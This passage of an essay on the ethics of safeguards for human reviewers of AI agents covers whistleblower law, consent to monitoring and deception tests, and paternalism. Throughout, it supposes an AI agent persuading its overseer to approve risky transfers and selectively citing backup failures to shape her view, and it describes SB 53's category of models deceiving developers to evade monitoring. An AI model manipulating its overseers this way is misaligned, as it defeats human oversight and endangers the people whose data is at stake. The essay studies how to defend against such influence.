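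She can refuse to approve and still be loyal to the company, which gave her the power to refuse for cases like this one. Its directors have good reason to want to hear about altered logs before a customer does. She should refuse, write down why and take the matter above her manager.

The board may listen to her and still decide to release the agent. Linda Keen, the Canadian nuclear regulator, could leave the final decision about the reactor she regulated to Parliament, which answered to the people who bore the risk. Tolland's board answers to shareholders, who stand to gain from the sale, while the people who drink the water bear much of the danger. Even after the board decides what the company will do, the question of whether anyone should warn those people remains open.

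This would not entitle Tolland to sabotage the release or publish the agent's code. She may be wrong, and her manager may know of a fix she has not seen. A confidential report to a public authority is a reasonable compromise, because an investigator can check her claim while the company keeps its secrets. It also helps protect against manipulation by the agent, which could persuade a reviewer to raise a false alarm as well as to grant a bad approval. An investigator who has never talked to the agent is more likely to notice this.

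Tolland's bonus for approving the release is the closest parallel to Sandford's lease. Judges developed the rule against conflicts of interest for people who stand to gain from misusing their power. The bonus gives Tolland something to gain, while the agent offers her nothing but arguments. So an employer that cites fiduciary principles to restrict her chats with the agent has an even stronger reason to stop paying its reviewers for approvals.

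The sums can be much larger than a bonus. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

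### What whistleblower law protects

California partly closed that gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act protects two groups of employees in different ways.

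Any employee may report a suspected breach of the law to the government, including a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer misleading the public about catastrophic risks or ignoring its own published safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They can report it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, also forbids contracts that would prevent such a report.

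The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". This means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
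- by escaping the control of its developer or user

If Tolland's employer were a frontier developer, her report about the water companies could well qualify. A leak of hospital records would probably fall far below the threshold, though she could still report it if it broke a privacy law.

SB 53 covers some cases in which a model manipulates its overseers. The law counts it as a critical safety incident if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. If the agent deceived Tolland in this way and her employer didn't report it, the law would protect her for reporting that failure.

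The protections have large gaps. They exclude contractors, although LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but legislators removed them, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Act does not cover warnings to the press or the public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Employees can also sue for damages, with the burden of proof shifted towards the employer, and this is a greater deterrent than the fine. The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

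For now, the United States has to rely mostly on state law. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The sponsors of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, were rewriting it so that state laws with stronger protections would remain in force. Another bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect both contractors and employees nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through in September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

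The European Union protects a wider range of people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and forbids employers from penalising them for reporting breaches of EU law through the proper channels. This protection was due to extend to breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, though some member states may apply it later. The directive already covered data protection and product safety, according to the law firm Kinstellar, so a reviewer worried about patient records did not have to wait for that date.

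People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can also report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. This process would be far too slow for a release planned for Monday.

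The European rules are narrower than California's in one respect, because a report must concern a breach of the law. The Commission began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, but amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed part of it, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains. Even dangerous conduct cannot breach the postponed requirements until they apply.

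### Guarding against both influences

Tolland's duty to the people at risk is a reason to protect her judgement from anything likely to distort it. Both the agent's arguments and her employer's control over her salary can do so. An employer that cites public safety to justify a second approver or a log of her chats therefore has to accept limits on its own power over her. It should not tie her pay to releases or punish her for refusing one, and it should leave her free to go to a public authority.

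The safeguards against the agent also have to take these protections into account, because a manager could misuse every one of those safeguards. Tolland's manager might learn from chat logs that she is gathering evidence for a regulator. A rule that removes reviewers who show signs of influence would let the manager easily remove her the week before a launch. Even requiring a second approver would help little if the manager could replace anyone who said no until two people said yes.

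The company can reduce these risks by giving the logs to people who have no stake in the release and letting them decide whether to remove a reviewer. A refusal should never count by itself as a sign of influence. It should stand until someone with the authority to overrule it does so in writing, with reasons, so that an investigator can later see who made the decision.

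## What an employee consents to by taking the job

Ruth Tolland's employer can give a much shorter reply to the charge of paternalism by saying that she agreed to the safeguards. She read and signed job terms that listed a second approver, a record of her chats and unannounced tests. Dworkin's definition of paternalism includes only interference without consent, so if her signature was valid consent, the safeguards she agreed to are not paternalistic, whatever the company's motives.

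### What her agreement changes

*Consent in Clinical Research* defines consent as communicating an intention to make it the case that someone else will not wrong you by treating you in a certain way. Consenting is an attempt to waive a right, and it succeeds if the consent is valid. For example, a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. A patient who gave permission can't complain about the incision itself, but can still complain if the surgeon bungles it.

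If Tolland has validly agreed to let the company read her chats, she has no privacy claim against its reading them. If the company appeals to public safety instead, she still has that claim, and the company has to show that the danger to patients is serious enough to outweigh it.

Tolland's agreement also helps answer the complaint that safeguards are disrespectful. Bromwich and Millum argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that a competent person has a power to alter their own claims and a claim against paternalism. An objector who insists that Tolland can judge the agent's arguments should accept that she can judge a contract too. Forbidding her, for her own good, to agree to monitoring would itself be paternalistic.

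An employee who takes the job can waive only her own claims. If a hospital engineer writes to her about a sick colleague and she pastes the message into a chat, the engineer has not agreed to let her employer read it. She also cannot accept, on behalf of the hospital's patients, the risk that a ban on contact will keep a true warning from reaching her.

An employer might also say that any sensible reviewer *would* agree to the safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist view on which some paternalism is justified because everyone would accept it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, people who know they are prone to depression might all accept brief interventions to prevent suicide. Such hypothetical agreement may be a good reason to interfere, but the interference is still paternalistic, and Tolland hasn't waived anything if she never actually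 agreed.

### When agreement counts

Consent is valid when a competent person gives it freely and with adequate information. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, so an agreement to commit a crime or become a slave does not bind.

The employer treats Tolland as competent to sign away some of her privacy but worries that a chatbot will talk her into a bad approval. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, offer a way to reconcile the two. Nobody is completely autonomous, they argue, but everyone above a certain threshold has the same right to decide. The threshold can be easier to reach for one decision than for another. When the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health assesses whether someone can consent to research, it tests their understanding of that study. Tolland can read a contract over a weekend, ask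 a lawyer about it and compare it with other offers. The agent may give her half an hour late at night and keep arguing throughout. She is competent to make both decisions, but she is better protected against a mistake when she signs the contract.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to consent. In another paper, Bromwich and Millum argue that people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. On that view, Tolland must know that she is permitting fake emergencies, but she need not have imagined how it would feel to learn that one was fake.

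The company also has to be honest with Tolland. DeGrazia and Millum hold that consent is invalid if someone deceives the person about a fact that would matter to the decision. If the contract describes the chat records as a technical archive, but the company plans to show them to the managers who set bonuses, she has not agreed to that use.

DeGrazia and Millum are more lenient about manipulation. In their example, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy, so the hospital sends in a young doctor who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes and gently scolds him, and he agrees to treatment partly to please her. They consider this morally questionable but think his consent is valid because he had all the information and could still refuse. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who flattered Tolland into signing would not have invalidated her consent, though pressure that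 leaves her unable to refuse might invalidate it.

### How far a signature reaches

Even valid consent covers only some acts. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) lists the question of what determines which acts a person permits among the main questions about consent. A boxer who enters the ring has agreed to let his opponent punch him but not bite him, even if no one mentioned biting.

Tolland could agree to the job, to a particular policy or to a single act. By taking the job, she accepts whatever an ordinary candidate would expect a reviewer to do, such as recording her decisions. By signing a monitoring policy, she accepts a practice she might not have expected. She would agree to a single act if someone asked her on Tuesday afternoon to let them read that morning's chat and she said yes.

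Asking a reviewer to consent to every act under a safeguard would usually be pointless, because it would interrupt her constantly and she would refuse if she had something to hide. Agreement to a policy can be enough, just as a patient consents to an operation rather than to each stitch. But the more a safeguard departs from what people expect of the job, the more explicit the agreement to it should be.

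| Safeguard | What Tolland should have agreed to |
|---|---|
| Second approver | The job, if its terms make clear that she will not approve risky actions alone |
| Limits on contact with the agent | The job, if its terms describe how reviewers receive information |
| Monitoring of her communications | A policy stating what the company reads, who sees it and how long they keep it |
| Manipulation tests | A policy stating that the company will sometimes deceive her |
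| Removal from duty | A policy listing the grounds for removal and protecting her pay |
| Limits on off-duty use | A separate agreement that she can refuse, or later end, without losing the job |

The entry on monitoring specifies who sees the chats because a person consents to particular people doing particular things. *The Scope of Consent* holds that consenting requires some understanding of both who will act and what they will do. Tolland may be happy for a safety team to read her chats but not for the manager whose product she has just refused to approve to do so. If the company gives the manager access, it cannot rely on Tolland's earlier agreement.

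A company may also change its testing policy after an employee signs. It might begin with a monthly test by email and later have the agent imitate a colleague's voice on the telephone. If knowing about the change might have affected her decision to sign, the company should ask for her consent again.

### Agreeing to be deceived

An unannounced manipulation test is the hardest safeguard to cover by consent, because it stops working if Tolland knows the details. Similarly, people behave differently when they know what a psychology experiment is about, so researchers sometimes mislead them.

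Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, starts from three conditions that the American Psychological Association set in 1992:

- The value of the study must justify the deception, and no equally effective method without deception may be feasible.
- Researchers must never deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, such as physical risks or unpleasant emotional experiences.
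- Researchers must explain the deception as soon as they feasibly can, and no later than the end of the research. This is called debriefing.

Wendler thinks these conditions leave out a harm, because some people mind being deceived even when the deception is mild. In a study of alcohol abuse, a researcher named Fleming hid questions about drinking in a general health questionnaire and told participants the truth afterwards. This mild deception upset a third of them. Two-thirds of those who were upset said they would take part in such research again, which leaves one participant in nine who was upset and would not.

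He proposes what he calls second-order consent. Before people enrol, researchers tell them that some details of the study have been deliberately misdescribed and offer to explain everything at the end. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can decline without penalty. American universities have adopted similar practices. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider getting consent in advance, and Colorado College notes that one exemption for harmless behavioural studies applies only if participants can agree beforehand to any deception.

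Tolland's employer could do much the same. Before she accepts the job, it could tell her that it will sometimes invent a request and try to talk her into approving it, that she will not know when, and that someone will explain each test within a day. The warning would harm the test less than it might harm an experiment, because psychologists worry that forewarned participants will behave unnaturally, whereas the employer wants Tolland to be watchful all the time.

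Warning a reviewer about tests lets her permit the deception, but the company still deceives her. Wendler says that patients in placebo trials are not deceived if they know that they may receive a dummy pill. They are uncertain about what they are taking, and any false belief comes from their own guesswork. But a patient in such a trial may have an even chance of getting the placebo. If Tolland reviews 40 requests a day and the company runs one test a month, only about one request in 800 is fake, so when the test arrives, she will reasonably believe that the fake request is real.

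In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke doubts that deceptive research can meet the usual standard of informed consent, and appeals instead to what he calls indirect consent. An employer that shares his doubt could let the reviewers elect a colleague who does no reviewing, sees each test in advance and can veto it. Tolland would then rely on the judgement of someone she helped choose, who knows all the details the company has to keep from her.

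That colleague could also deal with private objections. Wendler points out that people usually tell researchers about unusual concerns, such as an allergy, but cannot do so if the researchers have hidden the relevant part of the study. A reviewer whose father died after a hospital lost his records might accept tests in general but find one about lost records unbearable. Asking each reviewer in advance which subjects to avoid would take the company little effort.

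The comparison with research is weakest on the right to withdraw. A participant can leave an experiment at any time, and William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, a university guide, provides for people who learn of the deception and no longer want researchers to use their data. Tolland, however, cannot insist on reviewing hospital systems while refusing all tests, and a company that learns she has approved a dangerous transfer can hardly disregard it. Davis, in a blog post on research ethics, doubts that withdrawal is a full remedy even in research, because it gives people back some control but also makes their participation meaningless.

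A reviewer should therefore have other protections. She should be able to move to different work without losing pay if she comes to hate the tests. She should be able to challenge a result, since a request that looked absurd to its designer may have looked reasonable given the information she had. One failure should lead to training, not punishment, because it shows that the agent's method works on her, and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment suggest that it would work on many of her colleagues.

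William & Mary wants only trained people to debrief participants, because debriefers have to respond well to anyone who is upset. It also allows researchers to ask participants not to tell others what happened. The company could likewise ask Tolland to keep quiet about the test until her colleagues have faced it. But it should not ask her to keep the whole programme secret, because new reviewers would then sign without knowing what they were agreeing to.

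Tests could also endanger patients. Wendler warns that people who know that researchers sometimes lie may stop believing honest ones, including in cancer trials where lives can depend on trust. Tolland might dismiss a real report of a failing backup as another test. The company can reduce this risk by restricting who may deceive her. If only the agent's messages can be fake, and a call to a hospital engineer always reaches a real engineer who tells the truth, she has a reliable way to check. Her consent should therefore allow the company to mislead her through the agent, but never through the people she turns to for help.

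### Asking to be overruled

Tolland might also want a safeguard of her own, of the kind philosophers call self-binding. On a quiet morning, she might tell a colleague, "If I ever try to approve an outside transfer after a long talk with the agent, stop me, even if I insist."

The classic example is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he asks for release, then plugs their ears with wax. When the song begins, he signals to them to free him, and they add more rope.

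The story fits Tolland's situation surprisingly well. The Sirens offer Ulysses knowledge as well as beautiful singing. His crew cannot hear the song or anything he says in its favour, so the Sirens cannot use him to persuade them. A colleague who has not read the agent's argument is protected in the same way.

Ordinary consent does not explain why the crew may ignore Ulysses when he asks to be untied, because ordinary consent can be withdrawn. A patient who has agreed to have a tooth pulled can change her mind in the chair, and the dentist must stop. Self-binding works only if the earlier request sometimes overrides a later refusal, but if it always did, people who had bound themselves could never act on what they learned afterward.

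Some psychiatric patients make Ulysses contracts. Someone with bipolar disorder may ask her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during her next manic episode even if she then refuses. The doctors can attribute her refusal to the illness, which they can recognise by symptoms other than the refusal.

Tolland would have a log and an argument but no symptoms, so her case is closer to one that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will one day inherit vast estates, which he means to give to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit imagines the wife feeling bound to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

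But the older man isn't ill or bewitched. He may have become selfish, or he may have learned something about farming that the young man didn't know. The order in which they come doesn't give the young man authority over the older man or make the older man right.

In the morning, Tolland hasn't heard the agent's argument and knows nothing about that night's backup. By evening she knows more, but cannot tell how far the agent has shaped her view of it. Because she could foresee that she might feel convinced, her request can reasonably rule that out as a ground for release. But it should let new facts count if someone other than the agent confirms them, since she could not foresee those. Ulysses's orders also had a limit, since they lapsed once the ship was past the island.

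The question of authority is less troubling for Tolland at work than for the nobleman, because he owned his land and she does not own the power to approve. A colleague who holds her to her request therefore takes nothing that belongs to her. But if she asked the company to lock her out of the public model at home and then wanted it back on Friday night, her later wish should prevail, because her evenings are her own. A day's delay before the lock opens would protect her from an impulse without binding her to an old decision. Some workplace pension schemes already use mild self-binding. In Save More Tomorrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, employees commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions in advance.

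The arrangement can fail in two ways. If the company has every new reviewer sign a form asking colleagues to overrule her, the request is company policy, and she has not bound herself in any meaningful sense. A reviewer who works with the agent every day also may not be thinking clearly when she makes the request. The agent could encourage her to promise never to stop a job without a long discussion first. She should therefore make such commitments before she starts working with the agent, or discuss them with someone who doesn't use it.

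### What no contract can take

In *On Liberty*, Mill set a limit on what people can agree to when he approved of the law's refusal to recognise a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. People normally leave a man's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty, but this choice gives up all his later ones. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free".

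The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as an argument for restricting someone's autonomy now to preserve it in the long run. On that reading, even Mill accepted a little paternalism. Alternatively, a court that refuses to enforce the contract arguably doesn't interfere with the seller, because it only declines to help the buyer. On either view, the seller's signature doesn't oblige a court to enforce the contract.

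No safeguard on overseers comes close to slavery, and Mill said that the necessities of life continually require people to accept particular limits on their freedom. He added that people should have some freedom to take back almost any promise that isn't about money. By that test, Tolland can agree to monitoring for as long as she works as a reviewer, since she can end it by leaving. A clause that let the company inspect her accounts for the rest of her life, or permanently barred her from using any AI model, would fail. OpenAI's attempt to make departing employees promise never to criticise it had the same fault.

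Simmons gives two possible reasons why some agreements do not bind. First, the right in question may be inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot give it up. This would cover a promise to believe whatever the company says about the agent. Second, it may be contradictory to create a moral obligation to do something immoral, which would cover a promise to hide a dangerous approval from investigators.

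Judges have argued for more than a century about which rights an employer can ask people to give up. In *McAuliffe v. New Bedford* (1892), a Massachusetts policeman lost his job for breaking a rule against soliciting money for political purposes. He said the rule violated his right to free expression. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the state's highest court, replied that McAuliffe might have a constitutional right to talk politics, but "he has no constitutional right to be a policeman". Holmes reasoned that most employees agree to give up some freedom of speech, just as they give up the freedom to be idle, and that McAuliffe could not complain about terms he had accepted by taking the job.

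If Holmes was right, Tolland has little to discuss with her employer, because she has no right to be a reviewer and can either accept the off-duty limits or work elsewhere. But even Holmes wrote that the city could impose any *reasonable* condition on its jobs. The rule about political money concerned a policeman's impartiality, so it doesn't follow that the city could also have told McAuliffe which church to attend.

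The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for writing to a local newspaper to criticise how it raised money and how much it spent on athletics. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who would later dissent in the railway drug-testing case, wrote that the government's power to refuse someone a job does not let it attach any condition it likes to that job. The Court weighed Pickering's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for Pickering. His letter contained some errors, but nobody had shown that he made them knowingly or recklessly, or that the letter had disrupted his teaching.

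Marshall also observed that teachers are the people most likely to have informed opinions about how schools spend money. Overseers are likewise the people most likely to have informed opinions about AI systems. A clause that made reviewers give up the right to discuss oversight in public would harm the public as well as the reviewers who signed it, because the public would lose some of its best-informed witnesses.

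*Pickering* would not protect Tolland in court, because she works for a private company. It also protects public employees less than it once did, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not cover what they say as part of their official duties. A government overseer could therefore have more constitutional protection for a letter to a newspaper than for a memo refusing an approval. *Pickering* is still a better ethical guide than *McAuliffe*, because its test depends on why the employer needs the condition. Requiring a second approver easily passes that test, but banning Tolland from discussing novels with a model at home fails it unless someone can show that those discussions affect her reviews.

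Legislatures can also ban a practice whatever a contract says. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the EU has banned AI emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the ban has limited exceptions. An employer in the EU that wanted to use software to monitor Tolland's face for signs that the agent was charming her could not rely on her signature and would have to show that an exception applied.

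### Overseers who never applied

Tolland answered an advertisement for a reviewer, but many overseers will be radiologists, judges or recruiters who chose their profession years ago, before it used AI systems.

The AI Act regulates the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to "assign human oversight" to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not require those people to be willing, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

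According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. This duty falls on the provider, and it does not mean that the overseer has agreed to monitoring or manipulation tests.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier without rewriting either article. The new date depends on why the law classes a system as high-risk:

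- *2 December 2027* for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and the administration of justice.
- *2 August 2028* for systems that are products, or safety components of products, under certain other EU laws, such as medical devices.

A recruiter's right to proper training and support as an overseer therefore begins eight months before a radiologist's. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

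The same regulation weakened a general duty that already applied. Employers once had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This makes informed agreement harder for people who never chose to be overseers. Even employers who want to prepare their staff may not know how. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter points out that judges have plenty of judicial training, but that there is little research on how to improve their handling of AI advice.

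Suppose a radiologist joined a hospital in 2015, and in 2028 it assigns her to oversee an AI tool that reads scans. She agreed to work with changing equipment and to have colleagues check her work, which clearly covers a second reader for difficult scans. It is hard to argue that she also agreed to let the hospital test her with fake patients and an AI's persuasive wrong diagnosis. The hospital should ask her to take such a test, and find a volunteer if she declines. If nobody volunteers and it imposes the test on her anyway, it can't claim that she consented and has to justify the test by the danger to patients.

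The AI Act may not even entitle a worker to advance notice of the change. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before a high-risk system is used *on* them, which does not obviously cover the people who oversee it. Oddly, the radiologist might have a clearer right to notice if the hospital used AI to monitor her, since systems for managing workers are on the high-risk list.

Ordinary users have even less of a role to consent to. The European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, so nobody has to train or support a man who lets an agent manage his email and bank account at home. Oversight is not his job, but the agent asks him to approve its actions much as Tolland's does, and it may be just as persuasive.

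Suppose the agent's provider makes him wait an hour before approving any large payment. He has no professional duty that could justify the delay, and most of the money at risk is his own, so his agreement matters more than Tolland's. A line in the terms of service that he never read is poor evidence of that agreement. The provider could offer the delay when he sets up the agent, explain its purpose and let him switch it off, perhaps with a day's notice so that the agent cannot persuade him to do so immediately. But if the agent tries to send his friends' private messages to a stranger, the provider may require a check he cannot switch off, because his friends never agreed to anything.

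## Soft and hard paternalism toward overseers

Suppose Ruth Tolland's employer gives her a second assignment, reading conversations between suicidal patients and a mental-health chatbot that one of the hospitals runs. She now spends her mornings on this. She sleeps badly, but she says she is good at the work and wants to continue. She has also grown fond of the agent that maintains the hospitals' software, and often stays an hour after her shift to tell it about her day. Her reviews are still as careful as they were before.

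Her employer thinks both habits are bad for her and wants to end them. It can't claim that patients are in danger, and she never agreed to let it manage her sleep or her friendships. If it intervenes anyway, it is being paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, so it needs an argument that paternalism is sometimes justified.

### The damaged bridge

Mill argued that if a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and there is no time to warn him, holding him back takes away no real liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and he "does not desire to fall into the river". He also allowed interference with children, and with people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think properly.

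In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), the lawyer and philosopher Thaddeus Pope gives the similar example of someone about to bite into an apple without knowing it is poisoned. A bystander who knocks the apple away stops them from eating poison, which they never wanted to do.

Soft paternalism also allows a brief interference to check whether a choice is voluntary. Tolland's employer could therefore take her off the conversations about suicide for a few days while a doctor explains how such work can affect people and asks how she is coping. If she understands the risk and still wants the work, she gets it back. The employer may not keep her off it merely because it would choose differently in her place.

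The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the most detailed account of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). He doubts that it is really paternalism, and he offers a useful test of claims that a restriction is for someone's own good. Parents do not imprison or hang their children for the children's own good, because the punishment would be worse than whatever it prevented. Similarly, if the employer cuts Tolland's pay when it moves her, its concern for her sleep is hard to believe.

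Feinberg also pointed out that some rules only look paternalistic. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Richard Arneson, everyone would prefer never to face a duel, but would fight to preserve their honour if one arose. A ban on duelling gives them all what they most want. Reviewers could be in the same position if each would like a break from the conversations about suicide but fears looking weak by asking. A rule that moved everyone to other work every three months would then serve the reviewers' own wishes. Tolland would lose work she wants to keep, but for her colleagues' sake rather than her own. The employer should ask the reviewers what they want before it relies on this argument.

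### How voluntary a choice has to be

The man at the bridge lacks a single fact, but most doubtful choices are less clear-cut, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. The most voluntary choices on his scale are those of competent adults who know all the relevant facts, are calm and face no pressure. The choice of a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt ranks near the bottom. Coercion, ignorance, tiredness, strong emotion, lack of time or subtle manipulation, such as a suggestion planted under hypnosis, can make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg conceded that hardly any real choice is free of all these defects.

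He therefore asked whether a choice is voluntary *enough*, and argued that the standard should rise as the harm becomes more likely, more serious, or harder to undo. If a friend is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, you may tell him but not snatch the jam away. If a drunk man is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond, you should warn him. If he is about to jump into a dangerously deep stream, you may hold him back and question him until you are sure he understands.

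A greater risk calls for stronger proof that a choice is voluntary, but an outsider's low opinion of the person's goal does not. Feinberg thought that demanding stronger proof because the goal seemed not worth the risk would be a compromise with hard paternalism. Tolland's employer may think an evening chat with an AI agent is a poor use of her time, but this is no reason to question her more strictly. The employer would have a reason to speak up if she stayed late only to learn how the agent works and did not know that a training course would teach her more.

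By Feinberg's standard, Tolland's late chats need little checking if she loses only an hour's sleep and can stop whenever she likes. But she might be wrong that she can stop. Feinberg argued that people who try an addictive drug, wrongly believing they will not become addicted, do not really know what they are risking. If researchers found that people who become attached to an AI system struggle to break away from it, the employer should make sure Tolland knows this before accepting that she has chosen the attachment. The suicidal conversations need a more careful check, because changing jobs might not repair any psychological damage they do.

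### Removal from duty after signs of influence

Now suppose her reviews have changed, and in the past two weeks she has approved two requests and cannot explain why. Her employer may take her off reviewing to protect patients, whether or not she approved the requests voluntarily, because a leak would harm them either way.

Soft paternalism gives the employer a further reason to step in for Tolland's own sake, because a reviewer may lose her career if an agent tricks her into a serious leak. It also helps answer the complaint that removing Tolland shows contempt for her judgement, since suspending her does not override her judgement if her approvals did not express it.

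Whether an overseer acted voluntarily depends partly on how one describes the act. As Feinberg observed, a man who unknowingly puts arsenic on his eggs seasons them voluntarily but does not poison himself voluntarily. Similarly, if the agent lied to Tolland about a failing backup, she voluntarily approved a transfer that she believed would save the records, but she did not voluntarily send them to a thief. Stopping the transfer would then be soft paternalism, like taking away the man's arsenic.

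The case is different if the agent told her the truth and she accepted a risk that her manager would have refused, because she then approved what she meant to approve. The manager may overrule her for the patients' sake, but he should say that he disagrees with her rather than claim that the choice was not really hers.

When nobody yet knows which of these happened, removing her for a few days is like holding the man back from the bridge. Feinberg allowed this precaution when experience shows that people rarely do such a thing voluntarily, as long as further facts can overturn the presumption that the act is involuntary. He thought there were few clear cases, and he would not presume even that a person planning suicide was acting involuntarily, because people's reasons for suicide vary so much.

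An employer would therefore need records before it presumed that a kind of approval was involuntary. Suppose 20 reviewers each approved an outside transfer after a long, late conversation with the agent, and 18 withdrew their approval the next morning. The employer could fairly expect the next reviewer to do the same. Without such records, it may still pause Tolland's work because the possible harm is grave, but it has no grounds to assume that the agent manipulated her.

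The man at the bridge may cross once he has shown he knows the danger. Tolland has a weaker claim to return to reviewing, because the patients would share the risk.

### Influences that nobody notices

It is harder to say whether Tolland's approval is voluntary if the agent told her no lies but shaped her view in ways she never noticed. The argument that it is involuntary starts from hypnosis. Someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion may feel that she is choosing freely and may give reasons for what she does, but few people would say the choice is really hers. An agent could do something similar over several months by choosing which incidents to mention first. A warning helps the man at the bridge because he can then look at the planks, but Tolland cannot examine or resist an influence she does not know about.

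The argument against this is that unnoticed causes affect everybody all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of road markings painted closer together before a sharp bend. Drivers feel they are going faster than they are, so they slow down, but it would be odd to say they did so involuntarily. The behavioural scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler add that any way of arranging options makes some choices more likely than others. If unnoticed influence made a choice involuntary, employers could dismiss a reviewer's refusals as easily as her approvals, since her caution might come from the tone of a training session three years ago.

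An out-of-character approval also doesn't prove much about whether the overseer acted voluntarily. Arneson points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that people sometimes voluntarily act against their own settled values.

Road markings stay the same when a driver ignores them, whereas an agent can keep changing its approach until one works. This makes the agent more dangerous and justifies more vigilance. But it does not mean that every choice the agent influences is involuntary, since a good teacher also tries one explanation after another.

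Feinberg used Aristotle's distinction between acting *in* ignorance and acting *by reason of* ignorance. People who act in ignorance lack a fact but would do the same if they knew it, while those who act by reason of ignorance would choose differently. The employer could apply the distinction by telling Tolland what influenced her. Suppose an engineer finds that the agent mentioned all 4 backup failures of the past year and none of the 361 successes. If Tolland says she would not have approved the transfer had she known, her approval depended on ignorance. If she studies the full record and still approves, the choice is hers, whatever first gave her the idea. Similarly, the analysts in Anthropic's experiment might have learned that a coin flip chose their agent's side and still found the agent's argument sound.

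The test is imperfect because people tend to defend what they have already done, and Tolland's fondness for the agent may lead her to dismiss the engineer's finding. She should see the finding before the transfer goes ahead, preferably after a night's sleep. The test also requires somebody to discover what the influence was. That may be impossible after months of small influences, and nobody could then say with confidence whether her choice was voluntary. Her employer should then justify removing her by the danger to patients, without making claims about her state of mind.

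### When disagreement counts as a symptom

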